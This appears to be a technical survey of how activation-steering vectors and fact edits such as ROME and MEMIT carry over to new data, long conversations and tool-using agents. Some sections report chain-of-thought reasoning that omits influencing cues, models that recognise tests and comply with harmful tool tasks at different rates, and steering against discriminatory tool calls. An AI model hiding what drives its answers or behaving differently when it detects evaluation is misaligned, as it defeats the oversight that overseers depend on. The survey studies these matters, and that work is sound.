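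Nguyen and colleagues studied chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. People who monitor a model by reading this text need it to mention whatever influenced the answer. The researchers added a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it, and had another model judge whether the reasoning mentioned the cue. They counted reasoning that mentioned the cue as faithful, although a model can mention a cue without relying on it. Their vector was the average activation over responses that mentioned the cue minus the average over those that didn't.

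Steering worked reliably only in Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models tested, and even there the effect depended on the questions. The table gives results for the professor cue on exam questions (MMLU), reasoning puzzles (BBH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), with each vector fitted and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Responses that started mentioning the cue | Responses that stopped mentioning it | Net change |
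|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points |
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 points |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 points |

The small net effect on GPQA hides many changes in both directions, much like the negative slopes that Tan and colleagues found.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied vectors to cues and datasets that the vectors had not been fitted on. They compared each transferred effect with the effect of a vector fitted and tested in the new setting, and with the effect of the original vector in its own setting.

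| | Correlation with the test setting's own effect | Correlation with the training setting's own effect |
|---|---|---|
| Across four cues, all on GPQA | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Across three datasets, all with the professor cue | 0.97 | 0.22 |

A vector fitted on other data thus did about as well as one fitted on the data it was tested on. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors fitted on MMLU and BBH had almost no effect on those datasets but still increased mentions of the cue on GPQA.

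The correlations in the first column are too high because Nguyen and colleagues measured both effects on the same questions, against the same unsteered responses. If few of those responses happen to mention the cue, both effects look larger. To remove this shared error, they randomly split each test set in half, then measured the setting's own effect on one half and the transferred effects on the other. Over 500 splits, the correlation averaged 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for datasets.

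Halving the sample also adds noise, which lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship is perfect. The standard correction is

r_corrected = r / √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning how well each agrees with itself when repeated on the other half of the questions. The reliabilities were about as large as the correlations. With both at 0.41, for example, the cue correlation becomes 0.41 / 0.41 = 1. Nguyen and colleagues find that the corrected correlations are consistent with 1 for both cues and datasets, but the figure for cues is imprecise because the cues differ little compared with the noise. Noise also lowers the correlations with the training setting, but a similar rough correction would raise them only to about 0.2 and 0.3.

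The split-half test therefore supports the main finding for datasets and leaves it plausible for cues, but it doesn't make up for the small number of settings. Of the nine combinations of model and dataset, only Gemma 3 12B on MMLU showed a change of much more than 10 points, so the dataset correlation depends heavily on that one case. Each vector was also applied at a layer chosen for its training setting, so layer and dataset changed together. Layers probably don't explain the whole pattern, because vectors applied at different layers had similar effects on the same test set.

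If the finding holds more widely, a vector can be fitted on data quite different from what it will meet in deployment, as long as its effect is measured on data similar to the deployment's. The fitting data may even be templated, since vectors fitted on stock sentences that mention or ignore the cue did about as well as vectors fitted on the model's own judged responses, with average effects within two points in every model. Someone who wants to know the effect on customers' questions should therefore spend effort on collecting and scoring such questions rather than on making the fitting data resemble them. A good result on the fitting data is only weak evidence that the vector will work on other data, and the same is presumably true of geometric predictors of reliability computed from the fitting data.

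The results here also depend on the choice of score. On MMLU, the share of cue-following answers whose reasoning hid the cue fell from 31 to 5 percent, an improvement useful for monitoring. On GPQA, that share barely moved, from 39 to 37 percent, even though the share of all responses that mentioned the cue rose from 55 to 62 percent. Most of the new mentions were in responses that hadn't followed the cue.

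Vectors for stated confidence transferred more broadly. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) built them only from mathematics problems, but without adaptation they also changed three models' stated confidence on exam questions, trivia and questions about common misconceptions. Vectors taken from base models also worked in their instruction-tuned versions. The datasets differed in content, but the model always answered a question and gave a percentage, so the steered behaviour stayed almost the same.

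### From short questions to summaries and emails

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, fitted vectors for 36 writing-style traits in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The fitting prompts were short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?", with instructions to show or avoid the trait. They tuned each vector's layer and strength on the same kind of question, choosing the settings that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping the text coherent. They then used the vectors on a different kind of task, in which the model summarised articles or wrote emails based on a supplied document.

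On the short questions, steering worked best for traits that shape a whole reply in a familiar way, such as bullet points, a formal tone or step-by-step structure. It worked worst for forms such as rhyme, a screenplay or a tweet. The order changed on the writing tasks, where second-person narration and headers weakened a lot in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. More traits weakened in summaries than in emails. Subbiah and colleagues suggest this is because summaries are usually impersonal, so a strong style is less natural. The gain for tweets fits this explanation, since a summary is already a short text about something else.

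The size of these changes is uncertain because the scoring changed along with the task. One model rated replies to the short questions from 0 to 100, and a different model rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. If the second model were stricter about what counts as second-person narration, its ratings could look like a failure to transfer. The tuning also favours the original setting, because it picked the steering strength that scored best there. Scoring both sets of texts with both models would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the scoring.

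Users of a writing assistant usually want more than one trait, and each simulated user in this benchmark has about four preferences. On the short questions, adding a second vector lowered the average trait score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining the vectors. With four vectors on the writing tasks, most methods left the traits absent or weaker than neutral. A vector tuned alone may therefore need retuning whenever another is added, even if the prompts stay the same.

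### The same method in other models

Researchers usually fit a new vector for each new model, so only the method has to carry over. Tan and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that it does. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.769 under the original prompts and 0.586 under the changed ones.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested other methods on a much larger scale, with up to 36 models from 14 families, and found far more variation. They used 11 word tasks, such as antonyms and translation, and compared steering against a prompt with five worked examples. Besides function vectors, they tried task vectors, which replace an activation with one from a prompt containing examples. The table shows the share of model and task combinations in which steering without examples reached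 a given fraction of the five-example prompt's accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Tuning helped a great deal, but the best settings varied from model to model. In Mistral 7B, a function vector for country capitals needed the output of 128 attention heads to work. The original work on function vectors had found that about ten were enough in another model. Training a model to follow instructions made function vectors work better on average and task vectors work worse.

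Da Silva and colleagues also re-tested DoLa, which is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised accuracy from 0.26 to 0.32 in Llama 7B, which is from the only model family in the original study. It made no difference in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B, and it lowered accuracy from 0.44 to 0.39 in Qwen 2 72B. DoLa assumes that correct answers gain probability gradually from layer to layer, and Da Silva and colleagues attribute these results to that assumption failing in the newer models. In the models they examined, right and wrong answers became likely at the same late layer, so an earlier layer's predictions provided little useful contrast.

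The two studies are compatible. Tan and colleagues compared the order of traits in two chat models, while Da Silva and colleagues asked whether each method reaches a useful level in each model. The order can be similar across models even when a method is too weak to be useful in many of them.

### Steering compared with plain prompting

The table from Da Silva and colleagues also compares steering with prompting, and prompting usually performs better. Even after tuning, function vectors matched a prompt with five worked examples in only 28 percent of cases. Vectors do, however, avoid the computation needed to process the examples each time.

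Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared the two approaches on style and personality, at three levels of detail. In one case the broad goal is to sound enthusiastic, the middle goal is to do so with celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest is to include the word "hooray". A language model scored every reply from 0 to 4 for the intended trait, for following the user's request and for fluency, and the harmonic mean of the three penalises a low score on any of them. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the benchmark's three subject areas:

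| Method | Broad goal | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Mean-difference vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained by optimisation | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering did as well as the prompt when the goal was broad, but the mean-difference vector did hardly better than no steering when the goal was exact wording. The other two models showed the same drop. In those models, prompts with three examples scored higher than mean-difference vectors even on broad goals, with 3.08 against 2.69 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.33 against 2.68 in Llama 3.1 8B.

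One likely reason is that the usual method adds the same vector at the same strength to every token, while "hooray" belongs in only one or two places. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) supports this explanation. It trained simple steering models, whose strength varies from token to token, to imitate the effect of a prompt. These did better than existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on personas and on AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards many concepts. Prompting was still better on IFEval, which tests more complex instructions.

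Xu and colleagues tested each vector on new questions about the same trait, so their results show which approach is stronger in the original setting, but not which works better when the setting changes. The studies of chain of thought and writing preferences did change the setting, but they didn't test whether asking the model would have worked as well. A written request is the obvious alternative to steering for a preference such as headers in a summary, so the case for steering is incomplete without that comparison.

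### Changing the measure of success

Steering vectors are most reliable when only the questions are new. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tuned vectors for seven behaviours in four models and then froze every setting. The gains on new two-option questions closely tracked the gains on the tuning questions (rank correlation 0.945).

Raj also tested open-ended replies for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, and the effects of steering carried over to them unevenly. Panickssery and colleagues' original Llama 2 experiments had shown a similar mismatch between scores on multiple-choice answer letters and free text.

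A testbed may also leave out side effects. Raj chose the strongest steering that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit, judged by the cautious end of a confidence interval. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5 percent of the chosen settings both steered the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions, compared with 72.7 percent with a limit of three points. The one-point limit is hard to meet partly because sampling error alone can reach one point in tests of 1,200 to 1,500 questions. A greater concern for deployment is that some vectors that passed still harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks.

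Researchers can also refit a vector in the format where they will use it. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) did this for open-ended questions, using complete right and wrong answers instead of answer letters. The mean-difference method again did best on most datasets, so the choice of method carried over to free text. The experiment does not show whether a vector fitted on answer letters would also carry over.

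### Which changes did most harm

| What changed | What stayed the same | What happened to steering |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the template | Task, model and scoring | Average accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.56 in Llama 3.1 8B (Nadaf) |
| An added instruction | Questions, answer format and model | Effects were smaller on average, but traits mostly kept their order (Tan and colleagues) |
| Dataset | Cue, model and judge | Effects ranged from 6 to 26 points in Gemma 3 12B, largely regardless of the vector's source (Nguyen and colleagues) |
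| Task | Vector and model | Some traits nearly disappeared and others grew stronger (Subbiah and colleagues) |
| Outcome measure | Vector, model and subject matter | Effects carried over unevenly from two-option questions to free text (Raj) |

Changing the outcome measure did the most harm. In the Llama 2 experiments, it removed the average effect of one vector and reversed that of another, even though the model and the subject of the questions stayed the same. Changing the task did the next most harm, but some of the losses in the writing study may be due to its change of judge. Changing the dataset altered the size of the effect severalfold, sometimes increasing it. Added instructions and new wording did the least harm.

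Steering vectors thus hold up best under the changes that researchers can make most easily, by editing a template. Fitting a vector on two-option questions and then using it in a chat assistant changes the dataset, the task and the outcome measure all at once, and long conversations and tools add further changes.

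## Steering in long conversations and tool-using agents

Most tests of steering vectors end after one reply. In a conversation, steering also changes the model's later input, so evaluations have to weight later contexts by how often they occur under steering. When the model works as an agent, its output may also be an action, such as a database query or an email.

Small errors can accumulate over many turns. Suppose each steered reply has a 3 percent chance of starting a repetitive loop, and the model never recovers because it keeps copying its own earlier text. A test of single replies would find no loop in 97 percent of them, but after 20 replies only 54 percent of conversations (0.97²⁰) would still be free of loops.

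Steering also persists in stored activations. Each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, and the model caches them to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token. The model matches each later token against the stored keys to determine how much of each stored value to use. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) explains why the cache can amplify steering. A vector added at one layer changes the activations in all later layers, including the keys and values stored there. The next token draws on those altered values, and then the vector is added to that token too. The paper offers this as the intuition behind its own method, which alters the cache only once, after the model has read the prompt.

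### Twenty turns with the same vector

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen3 8B to work one of five concepts, such as islands or mathematical operations, into every reply of a 20-turn conversation. It tested each method on 30 conversations with the same series of follow-up questions, which made sense only given the earlier turns. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a rating of at least 1 counted as a pass. The table compares the average over the first three turns with the average over the last three.

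| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Linear-AcT, the best earlier method | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| The paper's own method | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |

The mean-difference vector pushed towards the concept as strongly at the end as at the start, but the model fell into repetition loops. With a system prompt, the text stayed fluent but the concept faded.

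The paper's own method also adds a single vector. It starts from the difference between the concept's average activation and the average over all concepts, then keeps only the part along directions in which examples of this concept stand out and examples of other concepts vary little. This filtering is meant to remove topics and styles that happen to be common in the fitting data. To test it, Xenos and colleagues took about 90 percent of the fitting examples from one group of topics. The unfiltered vector's score fell by 46 percent and the filtered vector's by 12 percent. An unwanted component may do more damage in a long conversation, because steering adds it again at every token.

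The comparison puts the mean-difference vector at a disadvantage, since it already failed on most of the early replies. The researchers also chose each method's settings based on first-turn results, and a weaker vector might have scored lower on that turn but kept working longer. With 30 conversations per method, their own method's nine-point lead over the system prompt could be due to chance.

They attribute the decline of the earlier methods to steering with a persistent cache. But every run in the comparison kept the cache, so the loops could also come from the repetitive text itself. Recomputing the cached activations from the text without steering would distinguish between the two explanations.

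### Conversations in which steering lasted

Steering can stay effective for longer if it stops once the model behaves as intended. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to hide a mistake or be dismissive. They then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. A second copy of the model played the user, for 5 turns in the honesty test and 10 in the compassion test.

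Adding a fixed vector restored both traits throughout, but it caused the most repetition, and in the 10-turn test the text became less coherent. Two other methods first measured where each activation lay along the steering direction. If v̂ is that direction scaled to length one, the position is ρ = h · v̂, and one of the methods applies the rule

h → h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and otherwise h → h

Here m is a threshold between honest and dishonest activations, and s is a position typical of honest ones. Both methods kept the text coherent for all 10 turns, probably because earlier steering persists in the text and the cache and has often already moved the activation past the threshold. The rule then adds nothing, while a fixed vector adds the same amount again.

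A fixed vector can still work late in a long conversation. *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the desired style partway through conversations of 5, 16 and 24 turns, then scored later replies by how well they matched the new style minus how well they matched the old one. At 24 turns, mean-difference steering scored higher than prompting in Qwen3 30B (0.50 against 0.34) and Llama 3.1 8B (1.38 against 0.96), and the judge rated its replies only slightly lower for quality. When the style changes, an engineer can replace the vector, but an old instruction stays in the transcript along with the replies written under it. Changing a style may also need weaker steering than making a model mention islands in answers about other topics, though nobody has tested whether this explains the different results.

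The unsteered model can change during a conversation too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. The effect of steering at turn 20 is therefore the difference from the unsteered model at turn 20, not at turn 1.

### A tool-call vector that transferred

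When a model works as an agent, it either calls a tool or replies in text at each turn. In some models the first token shows which, because every tool call opens with a special marker. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for a vector that controls this choice. They wrote pairs of coding prompts for Qwen3 8B that differed in one verb. The model called a tool to save a file when the verb was "write" and answered in text when it was "discuss". The vector is the mean difference in activations over 300 such pairs, taken at the last token before the reply.

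They then used the vector, without refitting or rescaling it, on simulated customer support conversations for a telecom company. The contexts were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long, and the model had access to 16 to 43 tools.

| Outcome | Held-out coding prompts | Telecom conversations | Random vector, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text replies that became calls when the vector was added | 100% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
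| Calls suppressed when the vector was subtracted | 100% | 36.7% | 1.5% |

Outcomes were easier to change on the coding prompts because Gong and colleagues kept only pairs in which the verb changed the outcome. Adding the vector raised the marker's logit by 7.4 on coding prompts and by 19.4 in telecom conversations, yet it changed fewer outcomes in the telecom conversations. In those conversations, the marker's logit must often have started further below those of competing tokens, or the vector must have raised their logits as well.

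One reason this vector transferred when so many others lose their effect may be that both tests measured the same outcome, whether the first token was the marker. The vector also acted only once, just before the reply, so its effect couldn't build up from token to token.

The instructions around the request probably mattered as well. On coding prompts, the average probability of a tool call was 0.85 with a neutral verb such as "handle" and 0.004 with verbs like "discuss". Both probabilities fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the instructions on how to format a call, and rose almost to one when they kept only those instructions. The formatting instructions thus create a strong tendency to call a tool, verbs like "discuss" suppress it, and the vector largely reverses that suppression.

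If telecom agents work the same way, the coding prompts and telecom conversations overlapped in the effect modifier, the feature that determines the vector's effect, despite differing in topic, length and history. This is still a hypothesis, which could be tested by varying the formatting instructions in the telecom conversations and checking whether the vector still works.

In six other models, each with its own vector, subtracting the vector suppressed 61 to 97 percent of calls, and adding it induced calls on 7.5 to 92 percent of text turns. The lowest rate of induced calls, 7.5 percent, came from Qwen3.5 4B, using a vector fitted on telecom conversations. Fitting on data from the target domain therefore didn't guarantee a large effect, although a fair comparison would need a vector fitted on coding prompts in the same model.

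### Whether a different action helps

The telecom test scored only the first token of each reply. It didn't check whether the model picked a suitable tool, filled in the arguments correctly or solved the customer's problem. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) has a similar result. A direction fitted with three tools also made calls to six new tools less likely. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) raised and lowered tool use in five models, but the extra calls mostly failed to improve results and often made them worse. A vector can therefore transfer well as a control on tool calls without helping the agent finish its task.

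Measuring the effect on the task requires running the agent to the end. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, did this about 82,000 times, using messages instead of vectors. They took 1,864 finished runs, went back to each step except the last, inserted a critique or suggestion, and let the agent continue. In runs that had originally succeeded on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, inserting a message at a random step lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that drop may be chance, because an agent that samples its actions won't repeat every success.

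The best step also depended on the type of message. Within a run, the rankings of steps for different types correlated at only 0.02 to 0.19. If steering vectors behave similarly, a vector applied at every step will help at some and hurt at others.

Task results can also improve for the wrong reason. Herbster and colleagues applied their honesty vector to agents playing *Among Us*, a game in which impostors lie to the rest of the crew. When they steered only the impostors, the crew's win rate rose from 49 percent to 95 percent with one threshold method and 80 percent with the other. The crew would also win more often if steering made the impostors play badly. When used for honesty, the method that produced the 95 percent win rate had reduced this model's general abilities more than the other method did, so the 80 percent win rate is better evidence that honesty itself transferred.

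### Harmful tool calls in other languages and larger models

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested transfer with requests to misuse tools, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They sampled four replies to each of 35 scenarios in five languages and recorded the share that contained a harmful tool call. The steering direction is a sum of activations, each weighted by its input's share of harmful replies minus the average share for that language. If half the replies to an input are harmful and the average is a quarter, the weight is +0.25. Subtracting the direction should make harmful calls less frequent.

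In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction fitted in one language lowered the rate of harmful calls by 44 percentage points in that language and by 20 points on average in the other four. The Spanish direction lowered the rate by 48 points in Portuguese. In Hindi, directions from other languages lowered it by only 5 points, while the Hindi direction lowered it by 40. A direction fitted on all five languages lowered the rate by 22 points in Arabic, which was not used for fitting or tuning, but the Arabic test had only 11 scenarios. Effects in Ministral 3 8B were about 5 points. Qwen3.5 9B made no potentially harmful calls in the tuning data, so there was nothing to suppress.

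To use a direction from a smaller model in a larger one, Bonás and colleagues had to translate it into the larger model's coordinates. They ran both models on the same harmless inputs and fitted a linear map from the smaller model's activations to the larger one's. The translated direction lowered harmful calls by 35 points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 8 points in Ministral 3 14B. They still had to tune its strength on the larger model.

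Their controls show that even an effect much larger than that of random vectors is weak evidence that a direction represents harmful intent. Random directions changed the rates in the larger models by less than 2 points. But when the researchers reversed the intervention to make harmful calls more common in Llama 3.1 70B, a direction fitted to shuffled labels raised the rate by 46.5 points, while the direction fitted to the true labels raised it by 27.5. The telecom test used only random vectors as controls, so the same doubt applies to what its vector represents, though not to its measured effect on calls.

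Estimates of the effect also varied by judge, from 12 to 39 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Most of these tests recorded proposed tool calls but did not run them. In simulated environments where the tools did run, a related direction lowered the share of Llama 3.1 8B runs with a harmful action from 59.5 to 41.5 percent. That direction was fitted to labels from a compressed copy of the model.

Both studies found that the direction of an effect carried over more reliably than its size. In *PRISM*, suppression worked in at least 19 of the 20 pairs of different languages for each of Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral, but its strength varied greatly.

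### When the model recognises a test

Researchers usually test agents in simulations, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's tests. This recognition can also change the effect of other interventions, in which case the measured effect is partly due to the simulation.

For example, suppose a vector lowers the rate of harmful tool calls by 0.20 when the model doesn't identify a prompt as a test, but has no effect when it does, because the model then refuses anyway. If the model identifies 90 percent of testbed prompts and 5 percent of real prompts as tests, the vector lowers the rate by an average of 0.02 in the testbed and 0.19 in deployment.

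Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, changed the weights of three 32-billion-parameter models so that their reasoning would mention more often, or less often, that they were being tested. They then gave the models harmful tasks that required a tool call, such as forging a university transcript. Each task had one version with a real name and one with an obviously invented name. The table shows how often the models made the tool call.

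| Model and type of name | Less test awareness | No change | More test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| QwQ, invented | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3, real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3, invented | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen, real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen, invented | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

More test awareness made QwQ and Distill-Qwen carry out more harmful tasks, while in Qwen3 the large effect came from less awareness. The models' written reasoning suggests why the direction of the effect can differ. In some passages the model treats the request as a test of whether it will refuse, and in others as a simulation in which nobody gets hurt. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will behave either better or worse in deployment than in tests.

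Another possible explanation for the Qwen3 results is that altering the weights weakened refusal in general, since both changes raised compliance, one of them only slightly. Testing random changes of the same size would help rule this out. The outcome measure also mattered, because Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in compliance when the models answered harmful requests in text.

Subtracting a steering vector may also leave some of the model's recognition of tests in place. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to output a marker whenever it perceives a test. Statements in the system prompt about whether the model was being evaluated changed the marker's frequency more than steering vectors did.

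The cues that reveal a test seem to change with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial details made up over 90 percent of the stated reasons. At around 12 billion parameters, they made up about 60 percent, while reasoning about the prompt's purpose and memories of known benchmarks made up about another 35 percent. The models gave these reasons when asked directly, and the same cues may not affect their behaviour when nobody asks.

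If the pattern holds in ordinary use, a small model could recognise a templated testbed from its format alone. More natural wording would remove much of that cue, but a larger model might still infer the prompt's purpose. This is one reason to test on real usage data.

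## Edited facts outside their test templates

Researchers have tested model edits on real usage data, including questions people typed into Google. Edits are easier to judge than steering because the model either gives the new answer or doesn't. But measured success depends heavily on how researchers pose the question and where they cut off the reply.

### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

To find where GPT-2 XL stores facts, Meng and colleagues ran it on 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its original value. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Much of that recovery came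 from the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the feed-forward network in one middle layer as a key-value store. The first half of the network turns the activation into a vector k, the key, which identifies the subject. A weight matrix W turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which holds what the model has stored about the subject. ROME changes W so that the subject's key produces a different value:

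Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

- W is the matrix before the edit and Ŵ the matrix after it.
- k* is the subject's key, averaged over 50 short texts that end with the subject. Each text has a random opening of 2 to 10 tokens.
- v* is the new value. A numerical search finds the vector that makes the new answer most probable while changing the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
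- C is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. It records which directions the model's other keys use.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ⁻¹ marks the inverse of a matrix.

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. Of all the matrices that do this, Ŵ changes the values of the other stored keys least, measured by squared error. For any other key k, the same equation gives

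Ŵk = Wk + s(k)(v* − Wk*), where s(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The number s(k) is the share of the edit that reaches a prompt with key k. It is 1 for k* and 0 for a key the edit doesn't affect. This makes s(k) the effect modifier at this layer.

The model processes text from left to right, so the key at the end of the subject depends only on the subject and the text before it. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle opened in" therefore produce the same key and receive the same change, although only the first is about location. For the second, later layers have to keep the change from affecting the output. A prompt such as "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" doesn't name the subject, so the edit may not reach it at all, and Meng and colleagues say that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. The key may also receive less of the change when the subject appears deep inside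 a long document, since the openings used to compute k* had at most 10 tokens.

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change to W in each layer as

Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the new keys, and the columns of M are the values they should produce. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME requires an exact match to the new value, while MEMIT minimises the squared error over old and new facts together. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that MEMIT recomputes the keys after each layer because changing one layer shifts the activations in later ones.

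### The usual scores

Most studies report three scores:

- **Reliability**, or efficacy, is the success rate on the prompt used for the edit.
- **Generalisation** is the success rate on paraphrases of that prompt.
- **Locality**, or specificity, is the share of other facts that the edit leaves alone.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 records from CounterFact, their collection of false facts. After they edited GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more probable than the true one on 100 percent of edit prompts and 96.4 percent of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was more probable 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer matched ROME on the edit prompts but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 percent.

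Comparing two probabilities is a lenient test, because the new answer can become more likely than the old one and still be less likely than a third answer. Yang and colleagues instead measured the fraction of the answer's tokens that the model got right. On CounterFact paraphrases, a corrected version of ROME scored 0.452 in Llama 2 7B Chat. The model also differs, so the scoring method may not explain the whole gap.

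Locality tests usually use prompts about other subjects, so they miss changes to unrelated facts about the edited subject. In 2023 Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues published a stricter specificity benchmark, with prompts that mention the edited subject in other contexts. The formula for s(k) explains why such prompts are difficult, since any mention of the subject can produce the edited key.

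### Questions that people asked

Yang and colleagues built a question set called QAEdit from three public collections. It has 3,610 questions people typed into Google, 11,313 from trivia websites and 4,326 short factual questions curated by OpenAI. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question and wrote a paraphrase. One edit, for example, teaches the model that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. The researchers edited a model only on questions it had answered incorrectly, 12,715 of them for Llama 2 7B Chat, and applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model.

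They scored every edit in two ways. The usual scoring gives the model the correct answer's length and earlier tokens. The realistic scoring adds a short instruction, lets the model continue from its own tokens until it stops, and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answer is correct. The table shows reliability in Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Method | CounterFact, usual | CounterFact, realistic | QAEdit, usual | QAEdit, realistic |
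|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning on the answer) | 1.000 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.611 |
| ROME (corrected version) | 0.996 | 0.836 | 0.955 | 0.585 |
| MEMIT | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.929 | 0.552 |
| MEND (a second network predicts the weight change) | 0.997 | 0.478 | 0.942 | 0.333 |
| WISE (a side memory holds the edits) | 0.999 | 0.521 | 0.998 | 0.216 |
| GRACE (a codebook holds the edits) | 0.998 | 0.013 | 0.983 | 0.012 |

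Under the usual scoring, all six methods look nearly perfect, and the one that does worst in realistic use scores higher than ROME. Paraphrases lower the scores further. On QAEdit, ROME's generalisation score falls from 0.744 under the usual scoring to 0.411 under realistic scoring.

Locality stayed high for most methods after a single edit. The clearest exception was FT-M in Llama 3 8B, which scored 0.610 on unrelated questions under realistic scoring, compared with 0.920 for ROME.

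### How much is due to scoring

Between the usual test on CounterFact and the realistic test on QAEdit, ROME loses 0.411. How much of this is due to scoring and how much to the questions depends on which we change first:

| Order of changes | Loss from scoring | Loss from questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring first, then questions | 0.996 − 0.836 = 0.160 | 0.836 − 0.585 = 0.251 |
| Questions first, then scoring | 0.955 − 0.585 = 0.370 | 0.996 − 0.955 = 0.041 |

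The questions thus matter little when the test supplies most of the answer, but much more when the model has to produce the answer alone. One possible reason is that the model has fewer chances to go wrong in a short answer such as "medicine" than in a longer one such as "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen".

Yang and colleagues conclude that the questions explain only a modest part of the decline. This is right on average across all methods and the three models they tested, where scoring accounts for a loss of 0.408 to 0.567 out of a total of 0.576. For ROME in Llama 2, however, the questions could account for more than half of the loss. Because the two scores measure different outcomes, the loss from scoring means that the usual score is a poor proxy for answering correctly, not that the edit became weaker.

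To separate the effects of each part of the scoring, Yang and colleagues changed one part at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Add an instruction | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
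| Have a model judge the answer | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
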